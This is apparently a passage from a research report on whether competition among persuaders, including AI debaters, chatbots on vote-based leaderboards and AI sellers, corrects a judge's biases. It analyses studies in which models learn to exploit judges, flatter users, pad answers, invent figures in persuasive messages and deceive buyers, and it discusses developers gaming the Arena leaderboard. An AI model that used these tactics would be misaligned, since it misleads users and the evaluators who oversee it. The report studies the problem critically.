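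Honest persuaders are at a disadvantage because the truth often includes randomness and so fits the facts less neatly than a made-up story. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. If the chance of success was the same each time, a reasonable estimate for the next company is 57%. But a persuader competing only with that correct interpretation can push an investor's estimate to 99%. An opponent who wants the investor to reach 57% can limit the estimate to 76% by telling a neater but inaccurate story. A debater rewarded for convincing a judge like this investor would therefore have a reason to overstate how well the evidence fits their case, even when arguing for the right answer.

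Schwartzstein and Sunderam also apply their model to the courtroom. In Bayesian persuasion, competing lawyers reveal everything and the jury reaches the correct verdict. When lawyers compete over interpretations, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without the disputed evidence. Adding evidence that is equally open to interpretation makes no difference. Facts that allow only one interpretation, such as blood on the defendant's hands at the scene, still affect the verdict. For a judge of AI answers, a failed software test may be such a fact, while an ambiguous document is not.

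The theory assumes that audience members do not think of new interpretations themselves and do not account for a persuader's motives or freedom to choose a story after the fact. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results survive some relaxation of these assumptions. If the audience will consider only some interpretations, competition may cancel only part of the evidence. They also cite research in which equally strong opposing political arguments cancelled out. This is consistent with the theory but does not show that the audience was judging by fit.

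### Whether financial advisers correct their clients' mistakes

People who misread financial evidence can pay an adviser to correct them, and many advisers compete for their business. In a 2010 draft of their study of this market, Mullainathan, Nöth and Schoar described the hope that advisers would reduce clients' biases, "especially given the competition between them".

*The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) describes a study in which trained auditors met financial advisers and presented different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that suited the advisers' financial interests, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others ran against those interests, such as a portfolio of company stock or of index funds with very low fees. An adviser who wanted to help would correct the returns-chasing and leave the well-diversified, low-fee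 index funds alone.

The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the biases that made the advisers money. They encouraged clients to chase returns. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had well-diversified, low-fee portfolios and so had no mistake to correct.

In a statement to Congress, Schoar said that the fees many advisers earn from their customers are a source of conflicts of interest. She added that honest advisers may struggle to compete when many customers know little about finance, because less scrupulous advisers can attract those customers with exaggerated claims. The findings also fit the curse of debiasing.

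The study did not compare areas with many and few advisers, so it cannot show whether competition made the advice better or worse. It also did not have a second adviser criticise the first one's recommendation in front of the client, as a critic does in debate. Such criticism might have helped, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite evidence that some investors ignore unbiased advice that would improve their returns. They suggest that honest advisers lose because they offer correct interpretations instead of compelling ones.

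### Competition among misaligned AI systems

Collina and colleagues apply Bayesian persuasion to AI and ask whether a user can do well by consulting several AI systems when none shares her interests. Each developer commits to how its system will answer questions, much as it does when it releases a finished model. The user knows how each system behaves, questions them and acts on what she learns. Each developer cares about what she does and chooses its system's behaviour with the other developers in mind.

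The main condition is that some weighted average of the developers' interests comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be developer *i*'s payoff. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to one, and a constant *c*, such that

| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The smaller ε is, the better the average matches the user's interests. Geometrically, the user's interests must lie in or near the range spanned by the developers' interests, which mathematicians call their convex hull.

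The paper's example is a doctor who consults medical AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each one's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.4 if the doctor prescribes its drug. Neither company's system can be trusted alone. But the average of the two payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.2 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the average favours the drug that benefits the patient more, and the condition holds exactly.

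To prove this, suppose the doctor would do better if one of the systems told her everything useful. Her gain would equal the average of the two companies' gains, so at least one company would also gain by releasing that system. But in equilibrium no company can gain by changing its system, so the doctor must already do as well as she would if told everything useful. If the condition holds only approximately, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned system. This version of the result assumes that a perfectly aligned system could teach her the best action, so she would make the same choice whichever company supplied it.

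Now suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which earns neither company a bonus. The average of their payoffs then favours either drug over no drug by 0.2. The smallest possible ε is 0.1, so under the guarantee the doctor can still lose up to 0.2. The two systems might expose each other's exaggerations without either mentioning that some patients would recover untreated. As in Milgrom and Roberts's model, competition offers less protection where the rivals' interests align.

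The proposer and critic in a debate do not usefully satisfy the condition. Their rewards depend only on the verdict, so no average of those rewards reflects whether the answer is right. Any guarantee for debate must come from the opposition between the two sides and the judge's ability to follow their arguments.

Collina and colleagues prove two more results that relax other assumptions. In one, the user reports her beliefs honestly during the conversation and then chooses an action somewhat randomly, favoring better ones. She still does nearly as well as if she had all the AI systems' information, provided that her information and theirs overlap enough and the conversation is long enough. The randomness lowers her expected payoff by at most log(*n*)/λ, where *n* is the number of possible actions and λ measures how reliably she picks the better ones.

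In the other result, she evaluates all the systems in advance and then uses only the one that serves her best. This guarantees her a payoff at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned system would give her, without any assumption about how much such a system could teach her.

The paper's experiments mostly test whether the condition is realistic. In one, the researchers had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person might, and created 100 imperfect copies by rewording its instructions. The best weighted average of the copies had about 52% less error than the best single copy. For average human film ratings, the reduction was about 71%, although an unweighted average did worse than the best single copy. Weighted combinations of nine language models' answers to American opinion polls also matched individual respondents better than any one model did.

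These results suggest that a weighted combination of models can match a user's interests even when no single model does. But the researchers found the weights by fitting them to the user's ratings, so the tests did not involve competition. They also measured average error, while the condition limits the largest error across all actions and sets of facts.

A separate simulation did include competition, with up to six developers represented by tables of payoffs. The developers took turns changing what they would recommend, and the user chose whichever system served her best. Her payoff never fell below the guaranteed level and was often higher. Adding a second developer usually helped her considerably. However, the simulated user never misjudged which system to choose.

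All of the paper's guarantees require a user whose beliefs are correct given what she has learned. Even the user who chooses somewhat randomly has correct beliefs, so a developer cannot exploit her mistakes by misleading her. This assumption separates the models in which competition helps from those in which it fails. Milgrom and Roberts's court may be naive about people's motives, but it interprets each document correctly. Mullainathan and Shleifer's readers prefer stories that agree with them, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's investor prefers explanations that make the past look inevitable, so a rival can win either audience without being accurate.

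Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes correct beliefs, and they call for methods that require less of people and systems. A user who overrates confident answers, for example, might choose the most confident-sounding system after her evaluation period. Developers would then compete to make their systems sound confident, and a developer that released a more accurate but less confident-sounding system could lose her as a user.

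## Who gains from exposing a judge's error

A user who overrates confident answers would be safer if some developer could earn money by pointing out her mistake. Markets often fail to offer that reward. For example, a hotel that teaches a rival's guests to avoid overpriced extras doesn't win any of those guests. In debate, the two sides compete for a fixed reward, so if a warning changes the verdict, one of them must gain. Whether that side has the right answer, and whether a warning is its best move, depends on the judge.

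### The market and debate compared

| | Hotel market with hidden charges | Debate before a frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains when the error comes to light? | The guest, but no hotel | One debater, by exactly what the other loses |
| Does the informed party stay informed? | Yes, towards every hotel, until the guest forgets | No, each debate starts afresh |
| What happens if rivals copy the exposure? | Competition removes any profit from it | The warning still helps the better-founded side |
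| Does honesty give an edge? | Only if the product is worth more than it costs | Only if the judge finds the true case more convincing |

Some buyers who learn a product's full price decide not to buy it. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a $50 printer that costs at least ten times as much to run over its lifetime. A debate judge, by contrast, must pick a side, so in the game that Kenton and colleagues used, every vote the proposer loses because of a warning goes to the critic.

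Irving and colleagues argue that rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest would be less safe than giving them opposed rewards, because nobody can define honesty in advance and two systems with a shared reward could collude on a consistent set of lies. Opposed rewards also remove the motive for the tacit cooperation that let pairs of sellers keep prices high in the laboratory. Even if debaters remember earlier debates, they have nothing to gain from cooperating when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

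An educated guest can use the lesson at any hotel, but a frozen judge keeps it only until the verdict.

Firms in the model of Heidhues and colleagues make no profit once they all compete on full prices. A debater, however, loses nothing if its opponent repeats a warning about padding, because the judge still gives less weight to padding. The opponent does more damage by copying the debater's answer. The original form of debate allows both sides to give the same answer, and then neither has a better case. The critic in the game of Kenton and colleagues cannot copy the proposer's answer, because it earns votes only when the judge rejects that answer.

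### Whether lies are easier to refute than to tell

Irving and colleagues claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A lie has to fit everything else the judge can check, so the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They hope that, if this claim is right, well-trained debaters would both tell the truth as convincingly as possible, each looking for details the other had missed.

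Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that the judge could not see. One debater says it shows a cat, marks a small rectangle and says the centre is the cat's green eye. The other, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. The first replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Each debater may reveal one pixel, so the argument narrows until a single pixel can settle it. They found it extremely difficult to lie in this game.

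They also ran an experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two programs took turns choosing the pixels, the first arguing for the true digit and the second for a false one. The true digit won on 88.9% of images if the second program had to commit to one false digit in advance, and on 74.4% if it did not.

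The lies that still worked mostly involved a few digits. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, was particularly easy, probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit. Under that rule, the honest debater could not correct the judge's predictable error by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The debaters in this experiment could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. Debates in words are harder to judge. In a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one inference, but the judge would still have to check it without knowing what most of the terms mean. The judge must also accept that one refuted point can decide a debate. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might keep believing a debater's emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown that another of that debater's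 points was misleading.

The claim also requires debaters of similar strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Even evenly matched debaters may face an argument so complex that neither can find its flaw. This matters because, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original proposal could treat one side's failure to refute an argument as reliable proof of the other's position. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical study, also warned that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie defeat the correct answer in some debates.

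*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates an earlier theorem about debates over the outcome of a long computation that may draw on human judgment along the way. One side reports the probability of each step, and the other can challenge any report, which the judge then checks. If the first side's claim is true, that side has a strategy that wins at least two-thirds of the time against any opponent, as long as small changes in those probabilities do not affect the outcome too much.

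This guarantee does not protect against evaluator bias. The theorem defines the right answer as the computation's output given the human judgments it uses. If those judgments are predictably wrong, the side that wins by following the rules may be defending a wrong answer.

### What a warning is worth

The following calculation is this report's own, and its numbers are only illustrative. The approach is similar to Hirshleifer and Osborne's model of lawsuits in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (2001), where each side's success depends on the defendant's actual degree of fault and on each side's effort.

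Suppose both debaters use the same trick, such as padding, equally well. Let *w* be the weight the judge gives to the trick, meaning the share of cases that it decides. Since the two sides are equally good at it, each wins half of those cases. In the rest, the judge considers the arguments, and the better-founded side wins with probability 0.5 + *d*, where *d* is the advantage of being right. Overall, the better-founded side wins with probability

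0.5 + (1 − *w*)*d*.

If *w* is 0.6 and *d* is 0.3, it wins 62% of the time. If it warns the judge about padding and the warning halves *w*, it wins 71% of the time. Its opponent's chance of winning falls from 38% to 29%, so the opponent would prefer the judge to remain unaware. One side therefore gains from exposing the error, unlike in the hotel market, where neither firm does.

In a debate between a proposer and a critic, which side gains from exposing the judge's error depends on whether the proposer's answer is right. If it is wrong, the critic gains from directing the judge's attention to the argument. If it is right, the proposer does, but in the shortest version of the game the proposer speaks only once, before the critic, so it can warn the judge about tricks in general but cannot respond to the ones the critic uses.

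The table shows what the same warning does to the chances of the side that is right when circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Chance before the warning | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 62% | 71% |
| The warning leaves less room for argument, so *d* falls to 0.2 | 62% | 64% |
| Neither side has the better case (*d* = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| The judge ignores the warning | 62% | 62% |
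| The judge disbelieves the truth (*d* = −0.2) | 42% | 36% |

### When neither side has the better case

When both sides use the same trick, such as padding, a warning about it makes the judge rely more on the arguments. Neither side gains from this if the arguments are equally convincing, which can happen when both give the same answer, or when both are wrong and neither can show why the other is. Padding that goes unexposed may do little harm if both sides are right, but if both are wrong, the judge gets no help from either.

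The critic may also have nothing useful to add. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles with five pairings of debater and judge. Critics improved the verdicts in three pairings. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and made no measurable difference.

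When only one side uses a trick, however, the other side can gain by exposing it even when *d* is zero. *Unshrouding for Competitive Advantage* describes a similar case in markets, where a firm may expose hidden charges because it and its rivals earn different amounts from them. Competition is therefore most likely to correct a judge's error before both sides have learned to exploit it.

Neither side gains from correcting an error that does not affect the verdict. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can often choose between several honest arguments that would all win, and can pick the ones that also push the judge towards some unrelated belief. They show that even if each round of cross-examination conveys only a little of this extra information, the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent is rewarded only for changing the verdict, so it has no reason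 to object.

### When the judge ignores the warning

A debater gains nothing by warning the judge about a trick if the judge still gives it as much weight as before. Some judges become less careful when a critic speaks. Elasky and colleagues reviewed how often the judges in their experiments had checked an answer themselves before reaching a correct verdict. One of the two judges that critics failed to help did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

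This judge and the other one that critics failed to help were each paired with a critic no better than the judge itself. The experiments included only five pairings, too few to separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a judge that does not check.

Kenton and colleagues found that a critic can identify the right verdict and still struggle to persuade the judge of it. They used the correct answers to train critics in two ways. Critics rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so accurately. Critics rewarded for persuading the frozen judge of the true verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

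*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared judges' accuracy before and after a debate, which separates what they learned from what they already knew. Human judges corrected their judgments, but weaker AI judges did not. If this holds more widely, warning a judge about an error helps least when the judge is a weak model, which many developers are likely to choose because it is cheap and fast.

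### When a new trick pays better

The better-founded side will leave out a warning that adds nine points to its win rate if it can use the same space for a trick that adds more. Suppose a new trick adds 15 points for a side that uses it alone. The better-founded side would win 77% of the time with the trick and 71% with the warning, so it would choose the trick.

Once one side introduces a trick, its opponent can copy it, and their advantages cancel out. But the judge still has one more distraction from the arguments. If this raises *w* from 0.6 to 0.8, the side with the stronger case wins only 56% of the time, six points less than before the trick. The side with the weaker case gains those six points, so it would benefit from inventing a trick even if it knew that its opponent would copy it.

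Heidhues and colleagues found in *Exploitative Innovation* that a firm may likewise welcome rivals copying its hidden charge, but there all the firms gain at the buyers' expense. Debaters cannot all gain from a shared trick, but the one who invented it benefits if they have the weaker case, because the verdict becomes more random when both sides use it.

Irving and colleagues identify a related danger in contests where only winning counts. A debater that is behind has a reason to gamble, much as a losing Go player starts a large fight. It may search for a subtle argument that could turn out to matter, but it may also tell a lie that will probably fail.

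However, warnings become more valuable as tricks accumulate. A warning that halves *w* gains the better-founded side *wd*/2, which is nine points when *w* is 0.6 and 12 when it is 0.8. Even if tricks decided every case, the warning would gain that side only 15 points in this example. If new tricks worth more than 15 points kept appearing, the better-founded side might never choose to warn the judge.

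A debater may also prefer to copy a trick that only its opponent uses rather than warn the judge about it. If the trick adds 15 percentage points to the opponent's chance of winning an otherwise even contest, the debater's own chance falls to 35%. Copying the trick raises that to 50%, while a warning that removes half the trick's effect raises it only to 42.5%.

Severe penalties can reverse that choice. Under Irving and colleagues' original rules, judges had to vote against any debater caught lying, so exposing a lie would win the debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* relaxed this rule in its experiments, and explains that if lies are easier to refute than the truth, the rule implies the best debaters should never lie. But an answer can be padded or overconfident without containing a false statement, and exposing those flaws does not automatically win the debate under this rule.

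### When the judge would reject the truth

Some judges are so attached to a false belief that arguing for the truth is a losing strategy, which makes *d* negative in the calculation. The side that is right does even worse after warning the judge about padding, because the judge then pays more attention to arguments that it misjudges. That side could raise its chance of winning from 42% to 50% by agreeing with the false belief, as its opponent does. Neither debater then argues for the truth, just as no firm can profit from being honest about a wasteful product.

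Irving and colleagues recognise this risk. People show *belief bias*, meaning they judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion instead of by its logic. A short debate explores only one line of argument, and that line may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Skilled debaters would probably try to influence the bias itself, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. Irving and colleagues propose testing this on questions where people's unaided answers are biased, to see whether adding a second or third step to the debate changes the bias.

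AI systems adapt their positions to the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what models believed before they debated. The models tended to prefer positions that suited the judge's persona over those that matched their earlier beliefs, even though they were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. The experiment shows how two opponents could end up on the same side of a question. It does not show that the models abandoned the truth, because a model's beliefs can be wrong.

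Debate can still help judges who begin with mistaken beliefs, though perhaps less than it helps others. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer half the time. The gain from debate was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics. Every judge in these debates heard both sides. If debaters could choose their positions and earned rewards for pleasing the judge, sceptical judges might never hear the other side.

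### Why a frozen judge needs the same warning every time

All these calculations concern a single debate. A frozen judge retains no warnings from one debate to the next, so a trick remains worth using in any later debate where nobody mentions it. Repeating the warning also takes up space in each critique. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they acknowledge that such limits can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

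Irving and colleagues had good reason to freeze the judge in their digits experiment, because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answer to each debate, and debate is supposed to work without that knowledge. With the judge frozen, only the debaters learn from one debate to the next, so any lasting defence against a trick has to come from their training.

That defence can disappear once it has worked. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to point them out. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training debaters against earlier versions of their opponents can sometimes prevent this, but not always. The judge still has all its original biases at the end of training, and if developers later train a system on its verdicts without an opponent, that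 system can learn to exploit those biases again.

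## AI systems competing for approval without answering each other

Unlike a critic in a debate, most AI systems that compete for approval are not rewarded for pointing out flaws in a rival's answer. When a user compares two chatbots' replies, or a shopping agent compares several sellers' descriptions, each competitor can only raise its own score. Training then favours whatever raises that score most easily, which may be giving better answers, exploiting the judge's biases more, or both.

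Suppose two equally good chatbots each win half of their comparisons, until one starts padding its answers and wins 60%. The other can get back to 50% by padding too. Neither then has an advantage, but either would fall to 40% if it stopped, so both continue and users read longer answers for no benefit. Newspapers that slant their stories towards readers' shared beliefs are in much the same position.

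### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. They presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

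For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members with different biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member gave an opinion of both messages and chose one.

El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model only on whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trained the model to predict what each audience member had thought of both messages. This could teach it which parts of a pitch had worked.

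Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Task and behaviour | Model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
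| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 53.0% | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 54.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

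Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten rows. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and contained fewer invented figures.

The paper's abstract makes the results look more dramatic by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The version with the 6.3% sales gain was trained by rejection fine-tuning, and its misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came from the version trained with text feedback. For elections, the abstract similarly pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism. The social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and 188.6% more disinformation, come from the same model.

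### How much deception the training added

The 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the same messages three times, and in two of those runs it flagged as many pitches from the untrained Llama as from the trained one, so the whole rise comes from the third run. The evidence on Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, because invented figures nearly tripled and all three runs gave similar counts. However, El and Zou repeated only the checking, so chance differences between training runs could still affect the results.

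The results also depend on the criteria GPT-4o used. It classed a message as disinformation if it contained numbers missing from the source. This catches some real fabrication, such as a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80, but misses false claims without numbers. GPT-4o identified populism by phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken", which a candidate may sincerely mean. It judged sales pitches by whether they recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd fit for a pitch that may itself be deceptive.

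El and Zou checked 20 messages by hand for each test. They agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them in every test except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. Half of each sample was harmful, but in the experiment GPT-4o flagged only one or two pitches in a hundred. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of harmless pitches, those errors would make up a large part of the flagged total, and ten harmless examples per test are too few to rule out an error rate that low.

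Deception cannot explain most of the gain in sales. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, Llama's win rate would have risen by only 0.3 points, but it rose by 5.9. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation explains at most 3.1 points of the 7.5-point gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many deceptive messages, the models mostly learned to persuade in other ways, while also becoming somewhat more deceptive.

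The rise in harmful content also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Averaged over both models and both methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%. But invented figures in campaign statements did not increase, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%. In social media posts, invented figures rose by 9%, compared with 71% for the first audience.

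The simulated customers seem to have predicted people's first impressions. In a test, 38 participants chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same rate as in the simulation. But the participants bought nothing, so they had no chance to discover that a pitch was false. El and Zou note that real users may penalise fabrications because they know things a simulated audience does not.

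### Whether competition caused the change

The competitors in this experiment were two messages from one model about the same product. The simulated voters believed they were choosing between two candidates, but both statements promoted the same person. Neither side could therefore win by having a better product or candidate. Customers also had to buy one of the two, so they could not punish bad pitches by buying nothing. These rules favour any exploitation that works, because the messages can otherwise compete only through clearer or more appealing writing.

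El and Zou report no control in which a model is trained without a rival. One such control could train a model on messages that the audience scored one at a time. If deception rose just as much, the pursuit of approval would be enough to explain it. A second control could train on a message picked at random from each pair, since fine-tuning might make a model less accurate whichever examples it learns from. Some evidence from training against AI judges suggests that side-by-side comparison speeds up reward hacking, so deception might well rise less in the first control. Without that control, *Moloch's Bargain* is evidence about training for approval, and competition mainly explains why a company would want to train a model this way.

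*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) comes closer to separating competition from other pressures. In its simulated markets, AI sellers read prompts describing higher platform fees, a debt crisis or a price war. When only their reputations restrained them, dishonesty accounted for about 3% to 4% of profits under all three pressures. Adding warranties reduced deception almost to zero under higher fees and the debt crisis, but in the price war it remained about as common as without them.

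Competition therefore weakened a safeguard that withstood other kinds of financial pressure. But the competitive pressure came from a prompt, and a model told that it is in a price war may simply act as it thinks a seller in that story would.

### Leaderboards decided by users' votes

The best-known public contest of this kind is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

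P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B).

Here θ is a model's underlying strength, and the logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability. The press and the AI industry take the ratings very seriously, so developers have good reason to learn what voters like.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased models and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points.

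Part of such a gain is luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but developers can still benefit from chance differences by discarding their lower scores. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer entered 20 identical copies and kept only the best score, that score would be about 20 points too high on average.

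The rest of the gain comes from choosing the version that voters like most, which may not be the most useful one. Training on Arena data offers a similar advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test resembling Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The experiment does not show whether the model learned voters' biases or became better at the kinds of question they ask.

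Llama 4 is a clearer case of a developer catering to voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version Meta had released publicly, which performed significantly worse, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

These tactics were exposed outside the voting. Users criticised the Llama 4 entry, and several researchers at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Cohere had not tested models privately before it began the study, so it had less to lose than Meta or Google from exposing the practice. This resembles the market models in which a firm that earns little from hidden charges draws attention to them. But Cohere had to publish a paper, because a company cannot use its model's answers on Arena to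 warn voters that the other answer comes from a version tuned to please them.

#### Corrections and where Arena stands in 2026

A leaderboard can also correct for a bias when it calculates ratings. If voters favour longer answers, it can estimate how much an extra unit of length helps and remove that effect:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + β × difference in length).

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a model of this kind to GPT-4's verdicts on a set of chatbot conversations. They estimated β at 0.163 for each standard deviation of length. If two models were equally good, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would win about 54% of the time. Collecting more verdicts would make the ratings more precise but would not remove the bias.

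They also estimated that GPT-4 favoured models from its own family enough to give one of them a 60% chance of beating an equally good model. This estimate is less secure because they gave no margin of error, and because their full correction raised the ratings of affiliated models, whereas removing favouritism alone should have lowered them.

Once a leaderboard removes the average benefit of length, padding should no longer raise a model's rating. But the correction works only for features that someone has thought to measure, and it can penalise answers that needed to be long. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so in August 2025 Arena left the style adjustment out of its search rankings while it studied the difference. In May 2026 it began correcting one set of votes for two further biases, one towards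 the answer on the left and the other towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers privately test several unreleased versions, as capacity allows. If a developer later releases one, its score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes remove the benefit of a lucky score, but not the advantage of choosing a version for its appeal to voters. A model released early on Arena must also be identical to the one the developer later offers the public, which addresses the problem with Llama 4. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time.

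Arena has also started to rely on more than votes. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models partly by what happens while they work, such as whether users download the files or ask for another attempt. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete.

These measures have also had errors. One score rewarded models for fixing a mistake after a user corrected them, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed that formula in September 2026. In October it replaced a simple rule for detecting failed computer commands with an AI judge, which may have biases that developers can learn.

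### Flattery as a way to keep users

People also judge chatbots by deciding whether to come back, and many like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days after users shared examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and that this had weakened the main reward signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, users in a small trial liked the new version, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

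Those ratings applied to single answers, so the model could become more flattering without a rival in training. Competition matters more after training, when a company decides whether to risk making its chatbot less agreeable than others.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the model again, which gives a company reason to hesitate before making its model less flattering.

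There is less evidence about paying customers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less. Many users complained that GPT-5 felt cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. This suggests that reducing flattery can have a commercial cost. But GPT-5 differed in other ways too, and some people had grown attached to the old model. It is also unclear from the complaints how many subscribers left for a rival, or whether any joined because GPT-5 was more candid.

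A rival that advertised a more candid chatbot could run into the curse of debiasing. Someone persuaded by the advertisement might keep their existing chatbot and tell it to be blunt. Others might understand that their chatbot flatters them and still prefer the flattery. The rival would gain most from users who want candour but can't get it by asking their current chatbot.

### AI shopping agents and AI reviewers

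Sellers may increasingly have to please AI agents that shop on people's behalf. The sales experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* is also a small test of this situation, because its simulated customers were AI models. El and Zou point out that training with simulated customers would match the real market more closely if AI agents did the shopping. A seller could try thousands of descriptions on a copy of the model that will do the buying, which isn't possible with a human customer.

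AI buyers can pay attention to prices and still miss the sellers' incentives behind them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets in which AI experts recommend and sell treatments to AI consumers. The experts earn more on some treatments than others, which gives them a reason to cheat. When the agents met only once and the experts bore no liability, the experts set prices that made the deal bad for consumers, and the market often broke down. Over repeated rounds, the experts learned to lower their prices and consumers came back.

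But the consumers responded to the low prices without accounting for the experts' incentives to cheat. Dishonesty was common, consumers did not punish it enough, and it became entrenched unless the experts had explicit instructions to care about others. A single expert often attracted most of the customers. As in markets with hidden charges, competition affected the price that buyers compared but had little effect on the rest of the deal.

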